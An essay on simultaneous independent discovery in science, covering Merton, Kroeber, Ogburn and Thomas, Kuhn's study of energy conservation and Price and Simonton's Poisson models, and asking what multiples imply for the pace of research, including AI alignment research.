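# Simultaneous independent discovery as evidence that science advances through chains of prerequisites

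## What multiple discoveries are and what they are said to show

A multiple discovery is one that two or more people or teams make independently, whether in the same week or lifetimes apart. For instance, Carl Friedrich Gauss described an efficient way to compute the discrete Fourier transform in a treatise of 1805, and James Cooley and John Tukey reinvented a similar method in 1965. The American sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples" and wrote that the history of science records thousands of them. He took them as a sign that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem.

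Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, think that research in their field proceeds in sequence, so adding researchers shortens it only a little. If multiple discoveries do show that science advances through chains of earlier results, several centuries of history might seem to support this view.

Three cases come up often. Isaac Newton worked out the calculus in 1665 and 1666, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz did so in 1675 but published first, in 1684. Charles Darwin wrote an essay on natural selection in 1844, and Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory in a letter that arrived in June 1858. Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker presented both men's work to the Linnean Society of London on 1 July 1858. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February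 1876. The office granted Bell his patent on 7 March.

Multiple discoveries still happen. On 23 November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, put the two releases about four hours apart. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the conjecture as a central algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The proofs establish that no arithmetic circuit, meaning a scheme of additions and multiplications, computes the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, in a number of operations that grows only polynomially with the table's side length n. Such circuits do exist for the determinant, a close relative of the permanent.

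### Terms

A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people or teams make independently, whether at the same time or years apart, as with VP ≠ VNP. A *singleton* is a discovery that, so far as anyone knows, only one person or team has made, such as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995. The qualifier "so far as anyone knows" matters because publication normally stops everyone else from looking. John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, summarizes Merton as claiming that singletons were "merely forestalled multiples". In a 1961 passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, Merton hypothesized that every discovery is "in principle" a multiple.

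A *prerequisite* of a discovery is an earlier result, tool or concept without which nobody could have made it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of the transistor, which nobody could invent until somebody had discovered electricity. A *prerequisite chain* is a series of discoveries in which each needs the one before it. Seventeenth-century navigators badly wanted a way to find their longitude at sea, and one approach was to read it from the moon's position. This required a theory of the moon's motion, and Newton's version of the theory required the mechanics of his *Principia*. The demand was strong well before the mechanics existed, but it could not replace them.

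The *wait* is the time between the arrival of the last prerequisite and the first discovery. Dutch spectacle makers had telescopes in 1608 and Thomas Harriot saw sunspots through one in 1610, a wait of about two years. The *gap* is the time between the first and the second independent discovery. Johannes and David Fabricius observed sunspots in 1611, so the gap was a few months.

The wait and the gap are easy to confuse, and much of the appeal of multiples comes from confusing them. The gap for VP ≠ VNP was four hours, but the conjecture had stood for more than forty years. The length of the wait can't be inferred from the gap, because it depends on which prerequisite came last. The wait may have been weeks or months if the last prerequisite was an AI model strong enough to find a proof, but it was decades if it was some piece of mathematics from the 1990s.

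*Serial depth* is the number of steps that must happen one after another before a goal is reached. Suppose discovery D requires A, B and C, none of which requires the others. Reaching D takes four discoveries, but the serial depth is only two, since three groups can work on A, B and C at the same time. Yudkowsky calls this "serial causal depth" and proposes the term as a better name for time considered as an economic resource. He argues that the twenty-first century is separated from the eleventh by a series of discoveries that were made one after another and would have been much harder to make in parallel.

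### The argument in five steps

The case for reading multiples as evidence about the pace of research runs as follows.

1. Multiples are common.
2. The co-discoverers shared little except the knowledge of their time, so it was that knowledge which made the discovery reachable.
3. Science therefore advances along prerequisite chains.
4. The chain sets the pace, and more researchers mainly speed the final step.
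5. Alignment research is the same.

Most of the material for the first three steps of this composite argument comes from Merton's paper, and the last two steps come from writers on AI. Each step needs its own evidence, and the kinds of evidence are quite different.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) brings together four collections of multiples: 264 assembled by Merton, 1,434 from the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, 880 from the Protein Data Bank (a public archive of molecular structures), and 624 breakthroughs that a language model picked out of a large database of papers. These counts don't show what share of all discoveries are multiples. Simonton's 1,434 cases run from 1350 to 1990, and could be a large or a tiny share of what people discovered in that period. The lists may also be too short. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*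 (2025) suggests that simultaneous discoveries may be common, and that a standard citation measure of how far a paper displaces earlier work can hide them, particularly when one of the simultaneous papers cites the other.

Even if multiples are common, that does not show that the knowledge of the time made them reachable, because there are at least two other possible explanations, one of which is chance. When thousands of researchers work on hundreds of problems, two of them will sometimes solve the same problem by coincidence, much as two people in a modest crowd will share a birthday. One therefore has to estimate how many double and triple discoveries chance alone would produce and check whether the record contains more.

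The other is loose description. Historians may give two different findings the same name, which leaves less of a coincidence to explain. This question of sameness arises even for mathematical theorems. As Aaronson reports, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, leaving constants aside, and OpenAI's shows that it needs at least about exp((log n)^(5/4)). Any polynomial n^k equals exp(k log n), so both quantities eventually outgrow every polynomial and both proofs settle the conjecture, but Anthropic's bound is stronger. According to Zhang, the two arguments share some ideas but differ at some of the key steps. The proofs count as one discovery if the discovery is the answer to the conjecture, but as two if it is the method or the exact bound.

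The claim that co-discoverers shared "little except the knowledge of their time" can also fail more directly, when they turn out to have shared much more. In July 2026 two teams solved the same open problem in unclonable encryption, a branch of quantum cryptography that relies on the fact that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted their proof at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time on 23 July, and Seyoon Ragavan posted his three hours and eighteen minutes later. Both teams had worked from the same talk, and both credited the same AI model with the central idea. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, the model was GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and the teams used it in different ways.

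One can read this case as two teams making the same discovery as soon as its prerequisite arrived. One can also read it as a single discovery, made by the model that both teams happened to consult. A shared talk and a shared model are much narrower than a shared state of the science. Older multiples may also have had narrow common sources, such as a shared teacher or a problem circulating in letters.

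Even if the knowledge of the time made a discovery reachable, the inference that science advances through chains of prerequisites depends on how soon discoveries are made once they are reachable. Some discoveries obviously depend on earlier ones, since nobody built a transistor before the discovery of electricity. But the argument needs the stronger claim that missing prerequisites are usually what holds a discovery up, in which case the waits should be short. If discoveries often arrive thirty or a hundred years after everything they need is in place, the prerequisites set only the earliest possible date, and something else (money, attention, luck, the right person) decides the actual one. Brooke remarks that simultaneous discovery has attracted philosophers partly because it seems to support a simple picture in which enough accumulated data makes the crucial innovation irresistible. Long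 waits would count heavily against that picture, however many multiple discoveries there were.

### Why a chain need not set the pace

The fourth step moves the argument from history to policy by considering the effect of adding researchers. The reasoning is plausible. Extra researchers can work only on what is already within reach, so they crowd around the next discovery and bring it forward a little, while everything beyond it stays out of reach until that one is done. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about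 the chip maker Intel, which could have afforded many more researchers but did not hire them to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expects its largest gains from discoveries that have to come after the current ones.

Still, science can advance through chains of prerequisites without those chains determining how fast it advances. Each discovery in a chain was once the next one to be made, so if more people would shorten the search for today's next discovery, more people would have shortened the earlier searches too. The whole chain would then have been completed sooner, in the same order.

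How much sooner depends on what a step consists of. A step can include *search time*, which shrinks when more people look for the answer, and *minimum step time*, which no number of people can shorten, such as the time needed to run an experiment or train a researcher. Suppose ten discoveries must come in strict order, and each would take a lone researcher five years. If all five years are search, and ten people search ten times as fast as one, the chain takes five years instead of fifty. If four of the five years are an experiment that nobody can speed up, the same ten people need 4.1 years per step, or 41 years in all. The order of the discoveries and the serial depth are the same in both cases, so a list of multiples cannot be used to distinguish them.

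Merton considers a discovery inevitable only when an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem, and he admits that nobody really knows how many scientists, or how able, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Historians ordinarily hear only of the people who succeeded. If funders cut the number of people on a problem far enough, he warns, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. So the number of researchers matters a great deal in his theory of chains. Trammell is interested in limits on parallel work, but thinks a shortage of people and resources has usually limited technology more in the past.

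Poor returns from adding scientists would not prove the fourth step either. Yudkowsky believes that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and he considers serial depth as one explanation. He also considers several others, including that problems get harder as fields grow, that new ideas have to wait for their opponents to retire, and that scientific bureaucracy wastes talent. He finds explanations like the last one most plausible, and these describe failings of human institutions that need not apply to minds in general.

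The claim that alignment research is "the same" is stronger than what its best-known proponents say. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022) argues that many people can study the behavior of existing AI systems in parallel, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds can't be shared out this way, because in the worst case it takes a new generation of researchers, trained on a half-finished theory, to move beyond it. So whether alignment resembles the sciences that produced the famous multiples depends on how much of it is conceptual, as well as on how many researchers work on it.

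Soares illustrates the stakes with a hypothetical in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of these divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on in parallel, and the other 100 form four 25-year blocks that cannot be shortened. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time to finish. Losing two of those years would make that impossible, even if in exchange they completed the 900 parallel person-years immediately.

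## The view that discoveries come once their prerequisites exist

This view reached modern social science through a dispute about heredity. Early in the twentieth century, many educated people attributed the achievements of nations to inborn ability, and the eugenics movement hoped to advance civilization by breeding abler people. The American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917), in *The Superorganic*, objected that ability is about equally common in every large population. The achievements of Athens changed enormously between 550 and 450 BC, although its hereditary makeup can hardly have changed in that time. A society's discoveries must therefore depend on what its members learn from earlier generations. Kroeber argued that a hundred Aristotles among our cave-dwelling ancestors would have done far less for science than a dozen plodding researchers of his own century.

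Kroeber drew much of his evidence from multiples. He argues that Wallace would have reached natural selection first if Darwin had lived fifty years later. If Darwin had lived fifty years earlier, the idea would not have occurred to him, or he would have discarded it, or the world would have ignored it. If both men had died before publishing, others would have supplied the theory "immediately, as history reckons time". Kroeber names none of these others, but infers them from how closely Wallace followed Darwin.

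Kroeber gives even more emphasis to the history of genetics. Gregor Mendel reported his experiments on heredity in 1865, and biologists took almost no notice. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak arrived at the same principles within weeks of one another. Kroeber concludes that Mendelian heredity dates from 1900, because "it could have been discovered only then", and that without these three men six others would have announced it within the year.

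But Mendel discovered the laws of inheritance in 1865, so the prerequisites for finding them must have existed by then. Over the next thirty-five years, biologists learned enough about heredity to see why his result mattered. Kroeber can date the discovery to 1900 only by counting a discovery from the moment the world accepts it. That definition makes it nearly a tautology that discoveries arrive when the culture is ready for them.

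One of Kroeber's better short examples is the liquefaction of oxygen, which Louis Cailletet and Raoul Pictet both achieved in the same month of 1877. That would be a striking coincidence if the state of chemistry had nothing to do with it. His South Pole example is weaker. Two expeditions reached the pole in one summer, but Roald Amundsen and Robert Scott were racing each other to a place that everyone knew was there.

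### A list of 148 cases

Kroeber thought that such instances would fill a volume. The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas later listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Thomas gathered the cases from histories of mechanical invention and of sciences from astronomy to psychology. Where the histories disagreed, she and Ogburn followed the usual account. They put question marks beside doubtful claimants and wrote "claimed by" where a dispute continued. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution differed too widely from William Harvey's.

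About ninety of the entries name just two people or teams, while the telescope has nine claimants. Some entries are very good cases. Friedrich Bessel, Friedrich Struve and Thomas Henderson each measured the distance of a star by its parallax, the small shift in its position as the Earth moves, and the list dates all three to 1838. Other entries are much weaker. The list credits the principle of hydrostatics to Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries apart, and the law of inertia to Galileo, Huygens and Newton, although Newton knew the work of the other two. Ogburn wanted to show that multiples are very common, not to count them all, and he granted that one could also compile a striking list of inventions made only once.

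According to the biographical article *William Fielding Ogburn*, one of the "great questions" Ogburn set himself early in life was whether great men change history independently of social forces. His answer treats an invention as the joint product of mental ability and existing culture. Ability roughly follows a bell curve, with inventors in the upper part, and the curve may hardly change over a few centuries. Culture accumulates during that time, so it is the obvious place to look for why an invention appeared in one century and not an earlier one. People had always wanted faster transport and ways to keep babies alive, but for most of history they had no means of achieving either. The airplane was not possible until there was an engine that was both light and powerful. Ogburn therefore amends the proverb about necessity and writes that "the existing culture is the mother of inventions".

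Ogburn used the same reasoning to explain the pace of invention. Most inventions combine things that already exist, as the telegraph joined known batteries, coils and circuits to a code. A larger stock of inventions offers more to combine, so Ogburn compared its growth to compound interest. If a stock of K inventions yields rK new ones each year, and r stays constant, then a stock that starts at K₀ grows to K₀e^(rt) after t years. Ogburn did not think r was constant. Steam power led to far more inventions than the steam turbine did, so he expected growth to come in jumps. He also allowed that hostility to novelty could slow invention. A larger population, he added, might bring more mental ability to bear on it, so even this early version of the theory gives the number of people at work some effect on the pace.

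Ogburn admitted that he could explain little of the exact timing of inventions. He said nobody can describe cultural conditions fully enough to tell why the airplane did not come ten years earlier, and that we call whatever we leave out chance. The wheel troubled him more, because he thought people had probably invented it only once, although rolling logs and domesticated animals seem to be most of what it requires. He supposed that other conditions must have been missing elsewhere, perhaps cutting tools, suitable ground or an urgent need. He may have been right, but one can say this about any invention that comes late or never. Ogburn and Thomas held that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place, but also that nobody can know those preconditions in advance, which makes the claim very hard to test.

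Ogburn also observed that different histories can lead to the same invention, which is evidence against the idea of a chain. Pottery may have developed out of basketry in Arizona, for instance, but that would not make basketry its only possible origin. If two peoples reach pottery by different routes, pottery is a multiple, but basketry is not a prerequisite for it. So a multiple can indicate that there were several ways to reach a discovery, in which case losing or delaying any one earlier result would have mattered less.

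### Singletons as hidden multiples

Merton used collected cases of multiple discovery to develop a theory of how science works. In a 1961 paper he sorted his 264 multiples into 179 doublets, 51 triplets and 34 cases with four or more discoverers. Later writers compared this distribution with what chance alone would produce. Merton thought it was normal for two scientists to make the same discovery, though most people find it remarkable. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as calling singletons, or discoveries made only once, "the residual cases, requiring special explanation".

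When only one scientist seems to have made a discovery, the explanation is usually that publication stopped the others. A chemist who would have solved a problem months later reads a rival's paper, drops the project and perhaps never mentions it. Merton thought that evidence of these hidden multiple discoveries survived in the abandoned notebooks, letters and reminiscences of scientists whom others had beaten to publication.

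The best evidence comes from discoveries that scientists kept to themselves, because publication could not stop others from looking for the same things. Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished when he died in 1810, and other people made many of the same discoveries without knowing of his. This resembles a natural experiment, and the result is what Merton's theory predicts. A proper test would require checking every sound result in such an archive, including those now forgotten, to find what share other people also reached and how long they took.

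Merton also looked at how scientists behave. They keep quiet early in a project and rush out premature papers to claim priority, which makes sense only if they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon. Sigmund Freud is his most detailed example. Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud showed an interest in priority, though his biographer Ernest Jones had written that such questions bored him. Freud persuaded Josef Breuer to publish their joint work on hysteria early because Pierre Janet had begun to anticipate it. He also looked back fondly on the years when he had no competitors and could let his publications lag far behind his knowledge. When scientists feared being beaten to a discovery, that is good evidence that they had rivals working on the same problem, but Freud's years of isolation suggest that this was not true of every problem.

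Kroeber held that genius is real but makes no difference to the course of civilization, since somebody else would always have made the discovery. Merton thought that both this view and its opposite, which credits every basic advance to a great mind, went too far. He described a genius as someone whose discoveries other people would eventually have made, though it would have taken many of them. He examined some 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and found that Kelvin acknowledged at least 32 multiples, which he shared with 30 other scientists, some of them great physicists and others merely competent. Kelvin alone had made discoveries that were otherwise spread among 30 people.

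This is a large concession to those who think people set the pace of discovery. If one exceptional scientist is worth thirty others, losing him delays some discoveries unless the thirty are available and working on the right problems. The prerequisites still make the discoveries possible, but their timing depends on the supply of talent.

Merton often pointed out that the theory of multiples was itself a multiple. Francis Bacon had set down its main ingredients about 350 years earlier, and Merton lists about twenty later writers who had stated it, including Macaulay, Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein. He calls it a hypothesis "confirmed by its own history", but this is weak confirmation, since the later authors could read the earlier ones. The history may even be evidence against the theory. Merton complains that writers kept restating the idea and hardly anyone developed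 it, although the facts were available in scientists' letters and diaries. He blames a reluctance to look closely at priority disputes, which embarrass a profession that prizes both originality and modesty. If he is right, a subject can have everything it needs for its next step and still not advance for centuries because people are reluctant to pursue it.

### The case for duplicated effort

If discoveries are inevitable, most researchers might seem superfluous, and paying several teams to look for the same result might seem wasteful. Complaints about duplicated research date back to at least 1828, when the followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon lamented that isolated scientists risked repeating one another's experiments. By the 1950s, American biologists had set up an exchange of information, partly to help funders avoid "wasteful duplication".

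Merton saw value in duplicated research because he thought discoveries were inevitable only when enough people were looking for them. If two teams make the same discovery and a funder pays for only one team next time, there may be too few people looking for anyone to succeed. Merton accepted that duplication may waste money on routine problems, which anyone who works on them seriously can solve, but he defended it for difficult problems on which much later work depends.

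Merton gave no formula, but a simple one illustrates his point. If each of n teams independently has a probability p of solving a problem within ten years, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10 percent, two teams give a 19 percent chance of a solution, ten teams give 65 percent and thirty give 96 percent. The tenth team adds almost four percentage points and the thirtieth adds less than half a point, so at some number the next team is no longer worth its cost. He called this number the optimum amount of redundancy and admitted that he did not know how to calculate it for a real problem. With ten teams there is also a 26 percent chance that two or more will succeed. The resulting multiple is a side effect of funding enough teams to make a solution likely. Adding teams helps less if they all try the same approach, because they are then likely to fail together.

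Merton also valued duplicates because a published discovery can still go unnoticed. He compared science to a noisy information system in which a signal may have to be sent more than once before anyone notices it. Mendel's laws are an example, since three papers in 1900 were much harder to overlook than one in 1865. Kroeber had attributed the same rediscovery to destiny. Duplicates also help to confirm that a result is true, although Merton noted that scientists have sometimes arrived independently at the same error.

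### Energy conservation and its prerequisites

Identifying what made a discovery possible is much harder than saying it was "in the air". The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn tried to identify what made the discovery of energy conservation possible in his 1959 paper, *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery*. The principle of energy conservation holds that energy changes form but its total stays constant. In particular, heat and mechanical work exchange at a fixed rate: W = JQ, where W is the work, Q the heat and J a constant, about 4.2 joules per calorie.

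Kuhn identified twelve pioneers of energy conservation. Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludwig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz announced quantitative versions of the general principle between 1842 and 1847. Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Carl von Holtzmann and Gustave Hirn held that heat and work were interchangeable and calculated a conversion rate between them or its equivalent. Friedrich Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus von Liebig described natural phenomena as forms of a single "force" that could be electrical, thermal or mechanical but was never lost.

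According to Bowler and Morus (2020), Kuhn argued that all this happened within about thirty years, and not a century earlier or later, because three elements of European thought came together: the availability of conversion processes, a concern with engines, and a philosophy of nature.

Laboratory experiments revealed the conversion processes. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 turned chemical action into electric current, and current could produce heat and light. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that a current deflects a magnet, and soon afterwards Thomas Seebeck produced a current from heat. Faraday produced a current from motion in 1831. By then a physicist could convert almost any of these "forces" into almost any other and back, and it was natural to wonder whether they were all the same thing.

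The discoverers of energy conservation needed a quantity that could be conserved, and engineers already had one. To compare machines, engineers multiplied the weight a machine lifted by how high the machine lifted it. This measure of work gave the discoverers a common way to compare their results. Joule, for example, began by asking whether electric motors could compete with steam engines and ended by measuring how much work it takes to heat a pound of water by one degree.

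Kuhn thought that several of the pioneers had gone well beyond their evidence, and he turned to Naturphilosophie to explain why. This German philosophical movement taught that a single power underlies all natural phenomena, and someone who had grown up with that idea would need less persuading that energy is conserved. Colding, for example, was a protégé of Ørsted, who held similar views.

The three factors are not equally necessary. A measure of work looks like a true prerequisite, because nobody could have computed an exchange rate between heat and work without one. Naturphilosophie looks more like an encouragement, which affects when a discovery comes and who makes it, but not whether anyone can make it. Joule got a long way by measurement, and others could probably have done the same a few years later even if no German philosopher had written about the unity of nature.

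Kuhn also doubted his own title, because he thought that no two of the twelve had really said the same thing. Faraday and Grove wrote about conversions in general but gave no exchange rate, while Carnot had a rate but not the general principle. Mayer calculated his figure from other people's data on gases, and Helmholtz derived conservation mathematically from assumptions about the forces between particles. The earlier papers came to look like versions of one theory only after physicists had put these pieces together in the 1850s. Kuhn therefore explains why the ingredients of energy conservation appeared in the same few decades, which is interesting but less surprising than twelve people independently finding the same law. Whether discoveries count as the same depends heavily on how they are described. Ogburn and Thomas, for example, list the conservation of energy and the mechanical equivalent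 of heat as two separate multiples and name Mayer and Joule under both.

*Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a July 2026 conference of historians of science in Edinburgh, re-examines the same case and identifies twenty pioneers and a rather different list of factors. It gives most weight to the growing acceptance that heat is a motion of molecules. Mechanics already had a conservation law for *vis viva*, a measure of motion equal to mass times the square of speed, and once heat counted as motion, the law could extend to heat. The paper also singles out Faraday, who argued that a battery cannot produce work without using up an equivalent amount of chemical action, and Liebig, whose muddled critique of the idea of a vital force in living things prompted both Mayer and Helmholtz to think about how organisms produce heat and do work.

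The paper's most damaging finding is that nearly all of the twenty had been in contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 had also circulated much more widely than historians had realized. Some of what Kuhn attributed to a shared intellectual climate may have come from people reading each other's work. Careful studies of the same episode also disagree about the prerequisites, which is a problem for the general theory. Both studies start from the discovery and work backwards, and a historian who does this will always find something that came first. A stronger test would be to find places that had the engines, the conversion processes and the right view of heat, and count how many of them failed to produce the principle.

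### A fixed order of technologies

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further than any of these authors. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he argues that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. He claims this only for their general forms. In his view, the electric light was inevitable, but the particular filament and fittings of Edison's bulb were not. As evidence, he cites the usual cases of simultaneous discovery and also compares regions that had little contact in prehistory but acquired many basic tools and crafts in a similar order.

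Prerequisites alone would not produce a fixed order. Three discoveries that do not require one another can come in any of six orders, even if a fourth has to wait for all of them. When separate societies follow the same sequence, something else must be limiting the possible orders. The most likely explanation is difficulty, since people everywhere tend to find easy things first. That would make the order predictable even where the later invention did not depend on the earlier one, so a shared sequence is weaker evidence of a chain than it appears.

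There are also exceptions. The Inca governed a large empire and built thousands of miles of road without wheeled vehicles. Someone who knew only the history of Europe and Asia might well have listed the cart as a prerequisite for such a state.

Even if discoveries had to come in a fixed order, that order would not determine when they happened. People began farming independently in the Near East and in eastern North America, but several thousand years apart. If both regions passed through similar stages, they did so at very different speeds, and the order of the stages cannot explain why.

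## The view that chance explains most multiples

Multiples would also occur if scientists made their discoveries largely by luck. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued this in lectures published in 1963. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and grab one of 1,000 apples on a tree at random. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with two or three, and many with none. If the apples are possible discoveries and the people are scientists, random reaching alone can produce many multiples, so a long list of them doesn't show that any particular discovery was due.

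### From apples to a formula

Take a single apple. Suppose that each of N people has a probability p of grabbing it, and that what one person does has no effect on the others. The probability that exactly k people grab it is then

P(k) = [N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

where the part in square brackets counts the ways of choosing k people out of N. Write μ for Np, the average number of hands per apple, and let N grow while p shrinks, so that μ stays the same. N!/(N − k)! is a product of k numbers that are all close to N, so multiplying it by p^k gives almost exactly (Np)^k, which is μ^k. Meanwhile (1 − p)^(N − k) approaches e^(−μ). This leaves the Poisson formula:

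P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

The distribution depends only on μ. A thousand people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance give practically the same distribution as a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance.

Price's tree has as many people as apples, so μ = 1. For 1,000 apples, the formula then gives about 370 that no one grabs and another 370 that only one person grabs. It also gives 184 doublets, 61 triplets and 15 quadruplets, which are apples grabbed by two, three and four people. Price compared these last three numbers with Merton's list, which has 179, 51 and 17.

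The match is quite good for such a crude model. The formula also predicts 264 apples with two or more hands on them, which is exactly Merton's total. That agreement doesn't support the model, because nobody knows how many possible discoveries there were, so Price was free to choose a tree of the right size.

### What inevitability would look like

More than a third of the apples on Price's tree go unpicked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discoveries become virtually inevitable. The formula makes discoveries nearly inevitable only if μ is large. For people to miss just 1 percent of the possible discoveries, μ has to be about 4.6. Quadruplets would then outnumber triplets, triplets would outnumber doublets, and doublets would outnumber singletons, but about two thirds of the multiples in Merton's list are doublets.

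An informal experiment by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon suggests what an inevitable discovery might look like. According to Simonton's *Creativity in Science*, Simon asked eight applied mathematicians over lunch for a smooth function to fit data that were exponential for large values and linear for small ones. Within minutes, five of them found Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body, which had earned Planck a Nobel Prize. If five in eight is the true success rate, the chance that all eight would fail is about 0.04 percent, and the most likely outcome is a quintuplet, in which five people make the discovery independently.

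Simon had already solved much of the problem for his lunch companions. He had the data, knew that a single function would fit, and put the question to people with the right training. Planck's contemporaries had no such help. The lunches suggest that the small probabilities in Price's picture apply to the whole task of discovery, which includes picking the right problem and believing that it has an answer. The last step can be close to certain once somebody has done both.

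### Simonton's case for chance

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has done more than anyone to develop the chance view. He examined the Poisson distribution in a 1978 paper and examined it again in 1979 using a list of 579 multiples, more than twice as many as Merton had.

Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, also proposes a theory of why the chances should be small. In his account, no scientist masters a whole field. Each picks up a personal sample of ideas from particular teachers and books, and sometimes from outside the field, then tries out combinations without knowing which will work. Most combinations fail. Two scientists with different samples will rarely find the same combination, but in a large field it happens occasionally.

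This theory predicts that people who make many discoveries will also take part in many multiples, just as someone who buys more lottery tickets will more often share a prize. Merton treated Lord Kelvin's 32 multiples as a measure of his genius. On Simonton's account, anyone who published several hundred papers, as Kelvin did, should have roughly that many. Both explanations could be true, since Kelvin may well have published so much because he was a genius, but the number of his multiples can't establish that he was one.

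Simonton fitted a μ of about 1.4 to Merton's list, 1.2 to the list by Ogburn and Thomas, and about 0.8 to his own. The table compares the actual counts with those the formula gives, including Price's version with μ = 1.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Formula, μ = 1.0 | Formula, μ = 1.4 | Simonton's list | Formula, μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 | 159 | unknown | 1,361 |
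| 1 | unknown | 368 | 223 | unknown | 1,088 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 156 | 449 | 435 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 73 | 104 | 116 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 26 | 18 | 23 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The formula fits Simonton's own list well but fits Merton's rather badly, whichever value of μ one picks. With μ at 1.0, it comes close for doublets and quadruplets but predicts only one case with six or more discoverers, where Merton had eleven. Raising μ to 1.4 barely narrows that gap and spoils the fit for doublets and triplets. At least for Merton's data, Simonton goes too far when he writes that the observed frequencies correspond "very closely" to a Poisson distribution and that this rules out any deterministic explanation.

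Simonton's other main argument is that independent discoveries of the same thing are often years apart. If the state of knowledge made a discovery inevitable at a specific moment, co-discoverers should make it at almost the same time. In one study that he cites, only a fifth of the multiples fell within a single year, and in more than a third of them a decade or more passed before the last independent discoverer finished. These gaps count against Kroeber's claim that Mendel's laws could have been discovered only in 1900, but they count less against the view that knowledge makes a discovery possible without determining when it happens.

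### Estimating from multiples alone

The first two rows of the table matter most for the question of inevitability, but their observed values are unknown for both lists. Merton and Simonton collected multiples, so their lists contain no singletons, and nobody could list the discoveries that no one has made. The predicted values in those rows are extrapolated from the rows below.

The method works as follows. If one removes the zeros and ones from a Poisson distribution, the average of what is left is

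μ(1 − e^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ))

Merton's 264 multiples had 682 discoverers, an average of 2.58 each. Setting the expression equal to 2.58 gives μ = 1.4, which is enough to calculate the missing rows.

A famous and complete data set shows how shaky this is. *The Poisson (and Related) Distributions* reproduces yearly counts, for each Prussian army corps, of soldiers kicked to death by horses. There were no deaths in 109 cases, one death in 65, two in 22, three in 3 and four in 1. The full table gives μ = 0.61, and the Poisson formula fits it well. If a historian had records of only the 26 cases with two or more deaths, the same method would give μ = 0.53. Although that is close to 0.61, it would lead the historian to infer about 154 cases without a death and 82 with one, when the true numbers are 109 and 65. The estimates would be this far off even though the model is a good one here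 and the records are accurate.

The results from Merton's list are even more fragile. If one drops the eleven cases with six or more discoverers, μ falls from 1.4 to about 1.0, and the estimated number of discoveries that nobody made roughly doubles, from 159 to about 330. Some of these large multiples are also the least reliable entries, because the number of claimants depends on how generously historians assign credit. Simonton points out that discussions of the discovery of oxygen sometimes turn a doublet into a triplet by adding Antoine Lavoisier to Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele, although both men had told Lavoisier of their results.

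Simonton also states that singletons outnumber all multiples together. The fitted values for his own list support him, with 1,088 singletons to 579 multiples, but those for Merton's list give fewer singletons than multiples, 223 to 264. Fitting a curve to a list that leaves out singletons can't settle whether most discoveries are singletons.

### A check on the formula

There is a way to test the Poisson model without knowing anything about the missing rows. Dividing P(k + 1) by P(k) gives μ/(k + 1), so that

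(k + 1) × P(k + 1) / P(k) = μ

for every k. If n(k) is the number of discoveries that k people made, then (k + 1) × n(k + 1)/n(k) should come out about the same all the way down the list. The unknown total cancels.

For the horse kicks, the ratio is 1 × 65/109 = 0.60, then 2 × 22/65 = 0.68, then 3 × 3/22 = 0.41. The next value is 1.33, but it means little because it depends on a single year in a single corps, and small counts make the ratio vary widely.

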